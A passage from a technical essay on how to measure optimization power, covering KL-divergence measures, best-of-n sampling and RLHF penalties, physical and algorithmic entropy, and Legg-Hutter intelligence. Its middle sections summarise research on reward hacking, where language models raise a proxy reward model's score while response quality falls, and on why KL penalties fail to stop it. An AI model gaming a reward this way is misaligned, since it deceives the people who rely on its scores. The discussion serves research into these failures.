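4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility.* If q and p have the same expected utility, the score is 0.
5. *Strict monotonicity.* An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. *Convex-linearity.* A random mixture of two actions scores the corresponding weighted average of their scores.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird", which rules out simply repeating expected utility.

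Optimization power meets the second, third and sixth conditions. It fails continuity because it can jump when two outcomes tie. In the three-outcome example, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits if the middle one is even slightly worse, but 0.58 bits if the two are equally good.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the six formal requirements leave almost no freedom. By convex-linearity, each outcome has its own score, and an action's score is the average over its possible outcomes. By strict monotonicity, these averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two sets of numbers can rank all gambles alike only if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. The outcome scores are therefore just utilities in different units. The fourth requirement fixes their zero point at the default's average, which gives

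OP = (expected utility under q − expected utility under p) / c,

where c is a positive unit that may depend on p and u.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel regard this as fairly strong evidence against finding an interesting measure that meets all six. The formula is still useful. People who train language models often report the gain in average reward over the original model, divided by the standard deviation of rewards under that model. This is the formula above with the standard deviation as c, so the default determines both the zero point and the unit.

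A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it seems to take more optimization than getting a menial job, even if the job pays better. One reply was that a measure might credit only *useful* optimization.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the same post describes, gives up convex-linearity and follows the idea in that reply. It uses KL divergence to measure how much an action disturbs the world. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high. If an action disturbs the world a great deal for a small benefit, its score counts only the disturbance needed for that benefit.

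The post writes the divergence as D(p‖q), averaging over the default. The reverse order, D(q‖p), is the one that language-model training uses, and its minimum has a simple form. Let t be the expected utility to be matched, and consider

q(x) = p(x) e^(λu(x)) / Z,

with λ chosen so that q's expected utility is exactly t. This *exponential tilt* multiplies the default probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with its utility. For any distribution r with expected utility of at least t,

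D(r‖p) = D(r‖q) + λE_r[u] − ln Z ≥ λt − ln Z = D(q‖p),

because D(r‖q) can't be negative. No other distribution reaches the target with less divergence. Doubling every utility halves λ and leaves q the same, so the score doesn't have the arbitrary scale of Wentworth's bits.

If two outcomes have utilities 0 and 1 and the target expected utility is 0.9, the only distribution that exactly meets the target gives the better outcome a probability of 0.9. The table compares this distribution's distance from two defaults.

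| Measure | Default: good 0.5 | Default: good 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Least D(q‖p), in bits | 0.53 | 5.51 |
| Least D(p‖q), in bits | 0.74 | 3.21 |
| Average optimization power, in bits | 0.90 | 5.98 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.80 | 8.94 |

The order of the two distributions matters most for near-certain success. If the good outcome is guaranteed, D(p‖q) is infinite, because some outcome with positive probability under the default has zero probability under the new distribution. The reverse divergence, D(q‖p), is 1 bit from the first default and 6.64 bits from the second, which equals the optimization power of the good outcome in each case.

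The even default also shows why convex-linearity fails. Certain success scores 1 bit and leaving things alone scores 0. An action that guarantees success with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves things alone succeeds 90% of the time, so a linear measure would give it 0.8 bits instead of 0.53. The measure therefore applies only to distributions, not to single outcomes. For actions that make things worse, the full proposal subtracts the least disturbance needed to return to the default's expected utility. The post proves that this version meets the first five requirements.

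The two defaults could even describe the same situation. Someone could start with one good outcome and one bad outcome, split the bad outcome into 99, and give all 100 outcomes equal weight. The distance from the default needed to give the good outcome a probability of 0.9 would then rise from 0.53 to 5.51 bits. If the 99 bad outcomes shared the original probability of ½, the distance would stay at 0.53 bits, because the tilt multiplies the probabilities of outcomes with equal utility by the same factor. Garrabrant's measure handles utilities well, but it depends on the default as heavily as optimization power does.

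### Best-of-n sampling

A language model gives researchers a default distribution they can run, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then adjust the language model to maximize the average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the ideal solution, which weights the original model's probabilities by e^(r/β) for reward r. This is Garrabrant's tilt with λ = 1/β.

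A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If no two responses tie, we can replace each reward with a rank u, the probability that a fresh draw would do worse. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank, and the best of n draws has the density n u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from the default is therefore

ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

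A response with rank u has an optimization power of −ln(1 − u), and the best of n draws has an expected optimization power of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n nats. For n = 1,024, this is 10.8 bits, while the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the default is 8.6 bits.

Much of the gap is the 1.44 bits of optimization power that luck alone produces on average, even for n = 1, where the KL divergence is 0. The rest arises because best-of-n selection only loosely determines where the chosen response ranks in the default distribution. About one time in ten, the best of 1,024 responses is in the default's top 1 in 10,000, and about one time in eight it misses the top 1 in 500. Optimization power reflects the full rarity of each result, while this scatter in rank adds nothing to the KL divergence. In nats, the gap is exactly the differential entropy of the optimization-power score, which rises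 from 1 for a single draw towards 1.58 for large n.

Many papers used the formula for KL divergence as if it were always exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, and give the example of a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. However many samples we draw, the divergence can't exceed 1 bit, because selection can at most make the better response certain, but the formula gives 8.6 bits for 1,024 samples. The formula is accurate when the model has so many possible responses that the same one is unlikely to appear twice.

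Best-of-n sampling changes the default distribution almost as little as possible for the average reward it achieves. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study a variant in which the number of samples follows a Poisson distribution. If rewards are uniformly distributed under the default, this variant's KL divergence from the default is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponential tilt with the same average reward. Nearly all of its divergence would therefore count under Garrabrant's measure.

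### Spending KL on an imperfect reward

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Selecting hard for its score can produce *over-optimization*, also called reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) in place of people. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

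With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants a and b that depended on the proxy. Under the first law, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers proposed this law after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second law also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

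Garrabrant's measure explains the square root. If rewards under the default follow a bell curve, an exponential tilt shifts the curve without changing its width. A gain of g standard deviations then requires a KL divergence of g²/2 nats from the default, so a gain of one standard deviation requires 0.72 bits and a gain of four requires 11.5 bits. The largest possible gain with a KL divergence of at most K nats is √(2K) standard deviations.

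Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons, and rewards that follow a bell curve, the gain grows at most like the square root of the smaller of K and log M. A KL budget much larger than log M therefore adds little or nothing to the gain and may reduce it. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses. With noiseless labels, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. A straight line in log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for the exact shape is weaker than the evidence for slow growth.

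KL divergence is less useful for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. Changes to a model that have nothing to do with the reward increase the divergence without raising the score, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. Raw KL divergence would therefore be a poor warning sign. Garrabrant's minimum avoids the first problem because it doesn't count divergence that fails to raise the proxy reward. For a fixed default and proxy, it ranks methods in the same order as average proxy reward, and Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy reward.

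### What a KL penalty can prevent

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the model where its reward model is still reliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Later experiments also found limits to the KL penalty. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and found similar reward hacking at all of them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty helped, but that regularizing the training gradients instead worked better, especially with weak reward models. Some developers of large models now leave the penalty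 out, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which argues that limiting how far a model can move does not repair a faulty reward.

The penalty can also preserve the default's faults, so staying close to a default helps only if the default is better than what training would otherwise produce. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made the model hack less than the base model. A stronger penalty cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

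Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original model produces a response with a reward of one million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to 1 in 100,000 increases the average reward by 10 but increases the KL divergence from the original model by only about 0.0003 nats. More extreme responses further out in the tail allow the same gain with a divergence as close to zero as we like. Garrabrant's measure then gives zero to every improvement, however large.

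If the extreme rewards are errors and true utility has a light tail, such a model gets an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the original. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility is unbounded, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's expected utility grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13 nats from the default distribution and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These models therefore seem safe from the extreme failure, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible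 strings. Since over-optimization happens anyway, they suspect that the errors are not independent of utility, and that whatever earns an undeserved reward also tends to make the response worse.

### Actions and the states they lead to

For an agent that acts many times, the result also depends on whether the default distribution covers single actions or whole sequences of actions. The usual penalty compares the agent's action probabilities with the original policy's in each situation. Suppose the original policy presses a left-hand button half the time and the new policy presses it 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.03 bits per press, but over 100 presses it is 2.9 bits, and the probability of at least 60 left presses rises from 2.8% to 54%.

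Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose comparing policies by their *occupancy measures* instead of their actions. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later times counting for less. In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the policy's actions but moves the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

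The original insulin policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the original, while the best KL penalty on states and actions together gave −48.9. Training directly on the true reward gave −43.4. Penalizing states and actions together had only a small advantage in a traffic simulation, where penalizing states alone could do worse than penalizing actions. The action penalty and the state-action penalty are equivalent for a single response to a prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

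They also recommend replacing KL with the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts 1, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. The χ² divergence penalizes large departures much more heavily. In the heavy-tail example above, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, while the χ² divergence is about 100 million. The average reward cannot rise by more than its standard deviation under the default times the square root of χ², so this penalty limits the damage whenever that standard deviation is finite.

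### Strings and meanings

KL penalties for language models compare the probabilities of strings of text, but people usually care about what the text means. Suppose a model answers yes and no equally often, and phrases half of each formally and half casually. One round of tuning makes every answer formal but keeps the balance of yes and no. Another round, starting from the same original model, makes every answer yes but keeps the mix of phrasing. Each tuned model has a KL divergence of 1 bit from the original over strings. If we count the formal and casual versions of an answer as the same, the first model's divergence falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1 bit.

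Merging phrasings that share a meaning removes the average divergence between the two distributions over phrasings within each meaning. Kwa and colleagues split the divergence the same way in their proof, but they group outputs by reward instead of meaning. For an exponential tilt, the part due to phrasing is zero if the reward depends only on meaning. If the reward model also favours length or formatting, that part is positive, and style uses some of the KL budget.

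Merging strings treats two meanings as either identical or entirely different. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that reflects degrees of similarity. In its example, a model that described a picture with the word "cat" switches to "kitten" or to "table". KL divergence can't distinguish the two changes if the original model gave both new words the same probability. The paper instead uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures the least total distance probability must move between words to turn one distribution into the other, with words of similar meaning counted as closer. This produced better responses than KL penalties in the paper's tests, but someone still has to choose the distances between words. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes departures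 in the reward model's internal representation of responses, so the reward model's training determines which responses count as similar.

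## Optimization in physical state space

A default distribution describes the world without the agent, so someone has to pick out the agent before measuring anything. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) avoids this step by treating the agent and its surroundings as a single closed physical system. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad *basin of attraction* to a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way.

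A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. So does a team of people building a house, who replace a wall if someone removes it overnight. Bouncing billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The definition also excludes a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan had raised as a problem for other definitions. The cap keeps water molecules in a tiny part of the space they could occupy, but a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

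Flint grades optimizing systems by *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance they can withstand and how large those disturbances can be. Adding a robot that pushes the ball over barriers makes the ball-and-valley system more robust, although changing one bit in the robot's memory might ruin it.

A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that its definition of optimization is just the standard notion of an attractor and leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas an attractor such as runaway global warming heats only one planet. The research group Dovetail partly agrees in *Defining optimization*, which counts simple attractors as optimization but treats agents as the more interesting class. The objection limits what we can learn about agents from the definition, but the definition also has a more basic gap.

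### Broad and small

Calling a basin broad and a target small presupposes a measure. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it. With the step size in Flint's code, the basin has edges, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. The program reliably reaches √2 from positive guesses between about a billionth and about 15.9. It stops immediately if the guess is closer to zero than that, and guesses above about 22.4 overshoot by more at every step.

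Suppose any answer between 1.41 and 1.42 counts as a success. Measured by length, the target is 1/1,587 of the basin, or 10.6 bits. But the numbers a computer can store in double precision are denser near zero. If each of them has equal weight, the target is about 1/3,360 of the basin, or 11.7 bits.

Comparing the two sets by their number of points, or *cardinality*, doesn't work for real numbers, because the points of any interval can be paired one to one with those of any other. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* makes this point, also using square roots, and adds that counting can mislead even in a finite space if the system was likely to reach the target anyway.

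Flint calls the universe an extremely weak optimizing system at most, even though it drifts towards maximum disorder, because nearly all configurations are already close to that state. This judgment also depends on a measure. Consider a box of 100 gas molecules, each in the left or right half. If all 2^100 arrangements have equal weight, those with 40 to 60 molecules on the left make up 96% of the total, so reaching that range counts as 0.05 bits of optimization, but it counts as 2.3 bits if the 101 possible numbers of molecules on the left have equal weight instead.

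Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, ran into the same gap when they made Flint's definition exact for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that update together by fixed rules. They call a pattern robust for a target if it reaches the target in all of a given set of surroundings. An *eater*, for example, absorbs certain moving patterns called gliders and ends up alone on the board. A pattern looks more like an optimizer if the set of surroundings is larger or the target is smaller. They list several ways to measure those sizes, including the number of boards, the number of live cells and program length, but found none that was clearly correct.

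### Phase-space volume

In the Game of Life, two different boards can turn into the same board. For example, an eater with a glider approaching and an eater alone both end as an eater alone. In *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, Altair (2022) recommends studying reversible rules instead, under which different states never merge, because the laws of physics appear to be reversible.

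Classical physics also has a natural measure, which is volume in *phase space*. A particle's exact state consists of three numbers for position and three for momentum, so the state of N particles is a point in a phase space of 6N dimensions. If a closed system evolves from every point in a region of this space, the region moves and changes shape, but its volume stays the same. This result is called *Liouville's theorem*.

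For example, take a particle of mass 1 moving freely along a line, with a position between 0 and 1 and a momentum between 1 and 2. Its possible states fill a square of area 1. Ten units of time later, they still fill an area of 1, but the position can be anywhere from 10 to 21, and at each position the momentum lies within a range of at most 0.1.

At full detail, no closed classical system shrinks the volume of its set of possible states, so if every state in a basin ends up in the target, the target must have at least as much volume as the basin. Flint's definition therefore applies only after some coarse-graining.

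The ball in the valley comes to rest only because friction turns its motion into heat, so it is not a counterexample. If friction alone would halve the ball's momentum every second, the area covered by its possible positions and momenta also halves every second, whatever the shape of the valley. Uncertainty about the ball's state therefore falls by one bit per second, until the jostling of molecules sets a limit, while uncertainty about the state of the molecules in the ground rises by at least as much.

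Measuring by phase-space volume makes the small target in Flint's example large. A 1 kg ball that descends one metre releases about 9.8 joules of heat. At room temperature, this multiplies the volume available to the molecules by about 2 to the power of 3 × 10²¹, so for a given total energy, nearly all the volume belongs to states with the ball at the bottom. The target is small only if we record the ball's position and ignore the molecules.

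Any optimization in a sealed system is also temporary. Flint acknowledges that such a system eventually runs out of power and decays, and suggests either supplying power from outside or setting a time limit. Altair notes that a reversible world with finitely many states visits each reachable state equally often in the long run.

### The switch and the heat bit

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved (1) or destroyed (0). Forcing it to 1 means getting rid of one bit of entropy, for example as a photon of waste heat. The smallest version has an unknown switch, a heat bit known to be 1, and an operation that swaps them.

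| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states (switch, heat) | (0, 1) or (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| Uncertainty about the switch | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty about the heat bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty about the pair | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The swap is reversible because a second swap undoes it, so the two possible starting states lead to two different end states. Setting the switch to 1 without changing the heat bit would turn both starting states into (1, 1), which no reversible process can do.

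If you care only about the switch, the swap turns an even chance into a certainty. If you care only about the heat bit, it does the reverse. If you want both bits to be 1, your chance is even before and after the swap.

Yudkowsky writes that life largely consists of moving entropy out of variables we care about and into variables we don't. Without that division, he argues, optimization would be impossible under the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase. Reversibility alone doesn't rule it out. If N out of M equally weighted joint states are possible at the start, some reversible rule sends them to the N states that an agent ranks highest, even if its ranking follows no pattern. For a ranking without ties, that guarantees log₂(M/N) bits of optimization power, and no reversible rule can guarantee more. Yudkowsky's point still holds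 in a weaker form, though, because an agent with patternless preferences would probably have no practical way to carry out such a rule.

On this account, the agent's preferences determine which variables matter. An observer who doesn't know those preferences sees only that one bit of uncertainty has moved. The same process run backwards would look like optimization of the heat bit.

Entropy can also go into an agent's memory. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, lists three ways to reduce the entropy of one part of the world: releasing waste heat, absorbing the entropy into memory through measurement, and using information the agent already has. Suppose the agent's memory already contains a copy of a switch, so the possible values of (switch, memory) are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Flipping the switch whenever the memory is 0 leaves (1, 0) or (1, 1). This removes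 one bit of uncertainty about the switch without adding any elsewhere. The offsetting increase happened earlier, when the agent copied the switch into a blank memory and the uncertainty about that memory rose from 0 to 1 bit.

### Moving up an ordering

Altair's own account starts from an ordering instead of a volume. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a system has a set of states and a rule for how one state follows another, and it optimizes when its state moves up some ordering. The system need not contain an agent with preferences. Dovetail takes the same approach in *Order-theoretic optimization*, which uses one ordering for states and another for time. These two orderings are enough to tell whether a system is moving up, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize requires more, such as a probability measure or a utility function.

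To measure strength, Altair subtracts the optimization power of the starting state from that of the final state, so the result is 0 if the state doesn't change. Suppose three coins go from one head to three, and more heads are better. The difference is 2.81 bits if the eight possible sequences get equal weight, but 1.58 bits if the four possible numbers of heads get equal weight.

The choice of ordering also needs a justification, because any history that never repeats a state moves up at least one ordering, the one that ranks states by when they occurred. In a second unfinished post, *Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair argues that an optimizer is a good explanation only if its target is simple to specify, much as Yudkowsky did for patternless coin flips. Altair suggests looking for a fall in *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the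 state. Optimization towards any computable goal would supposedly produce such a fall, so nobody would need to choose an ordering or a coarse-graining in advance.

Reaching a target lowers the complexity of a system's state if the target is both simple and small. Suppose the system starts in a typical one of 2^n states, which takes about n bits to describe, and ends in one of 2^m target states. A program can identify the final state by describing the target set and then giving the state's position in it, which takes m bits. Complexity therefore falls by at least about n − m bits, minus the length of the target's description. If all states have equal weight, n − m is the optimization power of reaching the target, so this lower bound is optimization power minus a penalty for targets that take longer to describe.

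Complex states can satisfy a simple goal. Sorting a shuffled deck of cards lowers its complexity by up to 226 bits, but a casino wants a shuffled deck, and its shuffling machine raises the complexity by about as much. Altair argues that an optimizer's goal must be compressible because the optimizer is only part of the world and has to contain the goal. Even if that is true, not every state that satisfies the goal has to be simple.

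The complexity of a closed system as a whole also hardly changes. If a simple reversible rule governs the system, anyone who knows the rule and the elapsed time can compute the final state from the initial one, or the reverse. The complexities of the two states can therefore differ by little more than the length of a description of the rule and the time. Suppose a system has a million randomly set switches and a million heat bits that are all 1. Swapping each switch with a heat bit turns the switches into a string of ones, which a short program can print, but the heat bits become as complex as the switches were. An observer can detect the fall in complexity only by examining the switches separately. In the next draft, *draft inferring minimizers*, Altair asks how to apply complexity to a system's history, but the draft breaks off before giving an answer.

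### Algorithmic entropy

Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, combine program length with phase-space volume, using a definition by Péter Gács. They divide phase space into cells and give each cell x an *algorithmic entropy* of

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the cell's label and π(x) is the cell's phase-space volume. For large cells defined by a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, the label is short and nearly all the entropy comes from the volume. For tiny cells of equal size, the volume term is constant and only K matters.

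Splitting a cell barely changes the entropy of most states. If we divide a cell into 2^m equal parts, the volume term falls by m bits, but the label of a typical part takes about m more bits to describe. The entropy falls noticeably only for parts with structure that was not visible in the larger cell.

Ebtekar and Hutter use a bookshelf as an example. Given a catalogue of 1,000 books, specifying a random order takes about 8,530 bits. If the books stand in ten genre blocks of 100, in random order within each block, about 5,250 bits are enough, plus a short description of the blocks. If they are alphabetical, a short program can specify the order. These descriptions don't require deciding beforehand whether genre or the alphabet matters.

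Algorithmic entropy also doesn't depend on an observer's probabilities. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. An observer who averages over both possibilities calculates that the robot can do half a charge's worth of work, when it can do either a full charge's worth or none. Algorithmic entropy gives the right answer for the battery's actual state. They also prove a second law for individual states, in which the probability that algorithmic entropy falls by more than k bits plus a small constant is less than 2^−k.

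The definition still requires dividing the state space into cells so that the probabilities of moving to each cell depend only on the current cell, not on the system's history. Ebtekar and Hutter say it is an open problem which divisions come close to this. K also depends on the choice of computer, by up to about 100 billion bits in their pessimistic estimate, which is negligible for a steam engine but not for a bookshelf.

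Daniel C argues that algorithmic entropy makes an agent's capacity for optimization an objective physical fact. But the three ways of reducing entropy start by dividing the world into an agent, a part to be optimized and everything else, and the formula doesn't provide that division. Heat also dominates physical entropy. Freezing one gram of water lowers the water's entropy by about 10²³ bits and passes at least as much to the surroundings, as the swap does with the switch. Sorting the 1,000 books lowers the shelf's entropy by at most about 8,530 bits.

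## Program length as a base measure

Altair applies program length to states of the world, as do Ebtekar and Hutter. Other proposals use it as the whole base measure, so that things with shorter programs count as more common. Legg and Hutter weight environments this way, Kosoy weights policies, and Orseau and colleagues weight goals in an agent detector that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes. This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the cases first. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight, but program length gives each one a positive weight.

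### Universal machines and the universal prior

A *universal machine* is a computer that can imitate any other computer if someone supplies the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, its shortest program length, is relative to such a machine U:

K(x) = min {length of p : U(p) = x}.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of all n-bit strings can be printed by a program more than k bits shorter than the string. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, because no algorithm can always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually stop and print x.

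The *universal prior* gives x the weight 2^(−K(x)), so each extra bit in the shortest program for x halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. In a closely related version, coin flips generate the program that the machine runs. A program of length ℓ then has probability 2^(−ℓ), and a string's weight is the total probability of all the programs that print it.

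Changing the machine changes K by a limited amount. A second machine can run programs written for the first if they come with a fixed interpreter. If the interpreter is 50 bits long, a string's complexity is at most 50 bits higher on the second machine than on the first. Another interpreter limits the difference in the other direction. The limit is the same for every string, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expect it to be small for reasonable machines. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that it can be arbitrarily large for a badly chosen pair of machines.

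Relabelling has a similarly limited effect. A program that prints a cube's side length needs only a few more instructions to print the cube's volume, so the universal prior gives the two numbers the same weight to within a constant factor. This prior also limits the score of Armstrong's printer. All whole numbers together have a weight of at most 1, so printing 0 scores at most K(0) bits of optimization power, however many digits the printer has.

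A worse choice of machine adds only a bounded number of mistakes when someone uses the universal prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, because the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no similar bound holds for an agent that has to act.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

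Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward between 0 and 1. If V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, the agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum covers all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards. The weights depend on how hard an environment is to describe, and not on how hard it is to do well in. An intricate world that pays the maximum whatever the agent does has a small weight, although every agent succeeds there.

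By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It excels only at chess, whose rules take many bits to state, and it fails at much simpler tasks. A program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

Small changes in complexity can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose one game gives a reward of 1 to an agent that always repeats its last action, and another gives 1 to an agent that always switches. If the games' complexities are 10 and 12 bits, an agent that can only repeat scores 0.00098 across both games, and one that can only switch scores 0.00024. On a machine with a built-in instruction for switching, the complexities might be 12 and 10 bits, which would swap the two scores.

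### Bad machines

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by construction, but only if the score and the agent use the same machine. It starts with the universal prior over environments, updates on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that can make AIXI follow any computable policy. They take an ordinary universal prior and add a heavily weighted environment that behaves exactly as the prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. With ε = 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that disobeying leads to zero reward forever, so it expects less than 0.01 from disobeying and obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It never learns otherwise, because the added environment and the ordinary prior make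 the same predictions for an obedient agent.

If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while guessing by coin flip would get half right.

An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest intelligence score on the original machine. An ordinary AIXI can do just as badly if the scoring is changed instead. For example, if the scoring gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1, AIXI scores at most 0.001. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

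This is consistent with the limit on how far K can shift. With ε = 0.001, a program for the ordinary machine needs only about 10 extra bits on the dogmatic one. But those 10 bits cut its weight by a factor of about 1,000, which is enough to turn a high score into a low one on a scale from 0 to 1.

Leike and Hutter argue that excluding such machines by requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the weighting he needed does not exist.

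### One simple machine and a symmetric prior

An adversary can break the measure, but an ordinary choice of machine may work well enough. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested this with BF, a programming language with eight instructions. They added an instruction for randomness, generated random programs to use as environments, and averaged each agent's reward.

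In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, with random action last, simple learning methods next in order of sophistication, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, first. MC-AIXI did less well in shorter episodes because it learns slowly. Enlarging the set of symbols, or swapping the order of observations and rewards, did not qualitatively change the results. This is decent evidence that a simple machine can give sensible rankings, but all the variants closely resembled BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they had tried only one reference machine.

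Their test also used one bit of each program to decide whether to reverse all the rewards. An agent that acts at random then gains as much in one version as it loses in the other, and scores zero on average. On Leike and Hutter's scale from 0 to 1, the corresponding *symmetric* prior gives random behaviour a score of 1/2. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove that one can modify any universal machine in this way, given a suitable encoding. They also prove that every agent that ignores its rewards then scores zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

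Symmetry therefore stops "do nothing" from ranking first, but it doesn't settle how other agents rank. Suppose an environment first gives a reward of 0.01, then 0.9 for pressing left and −0.9 for pressing right. Its mirror image first gives −0.01 and then rewards pressing right. If a machine gives this pair nearly all the weight, an agent that goes left after a gain and right after a loss scores about 0.9, and one that does the opposite scores about −0.9. The prior is perfectly symmetric, but which agent counts as more intelligent depends on an arbitrary link between the first reward and the better button. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful, since a machine on which chess is easy to program would give a measure of chess intelligence. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the scale is universal.

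### The bias towards simple environments

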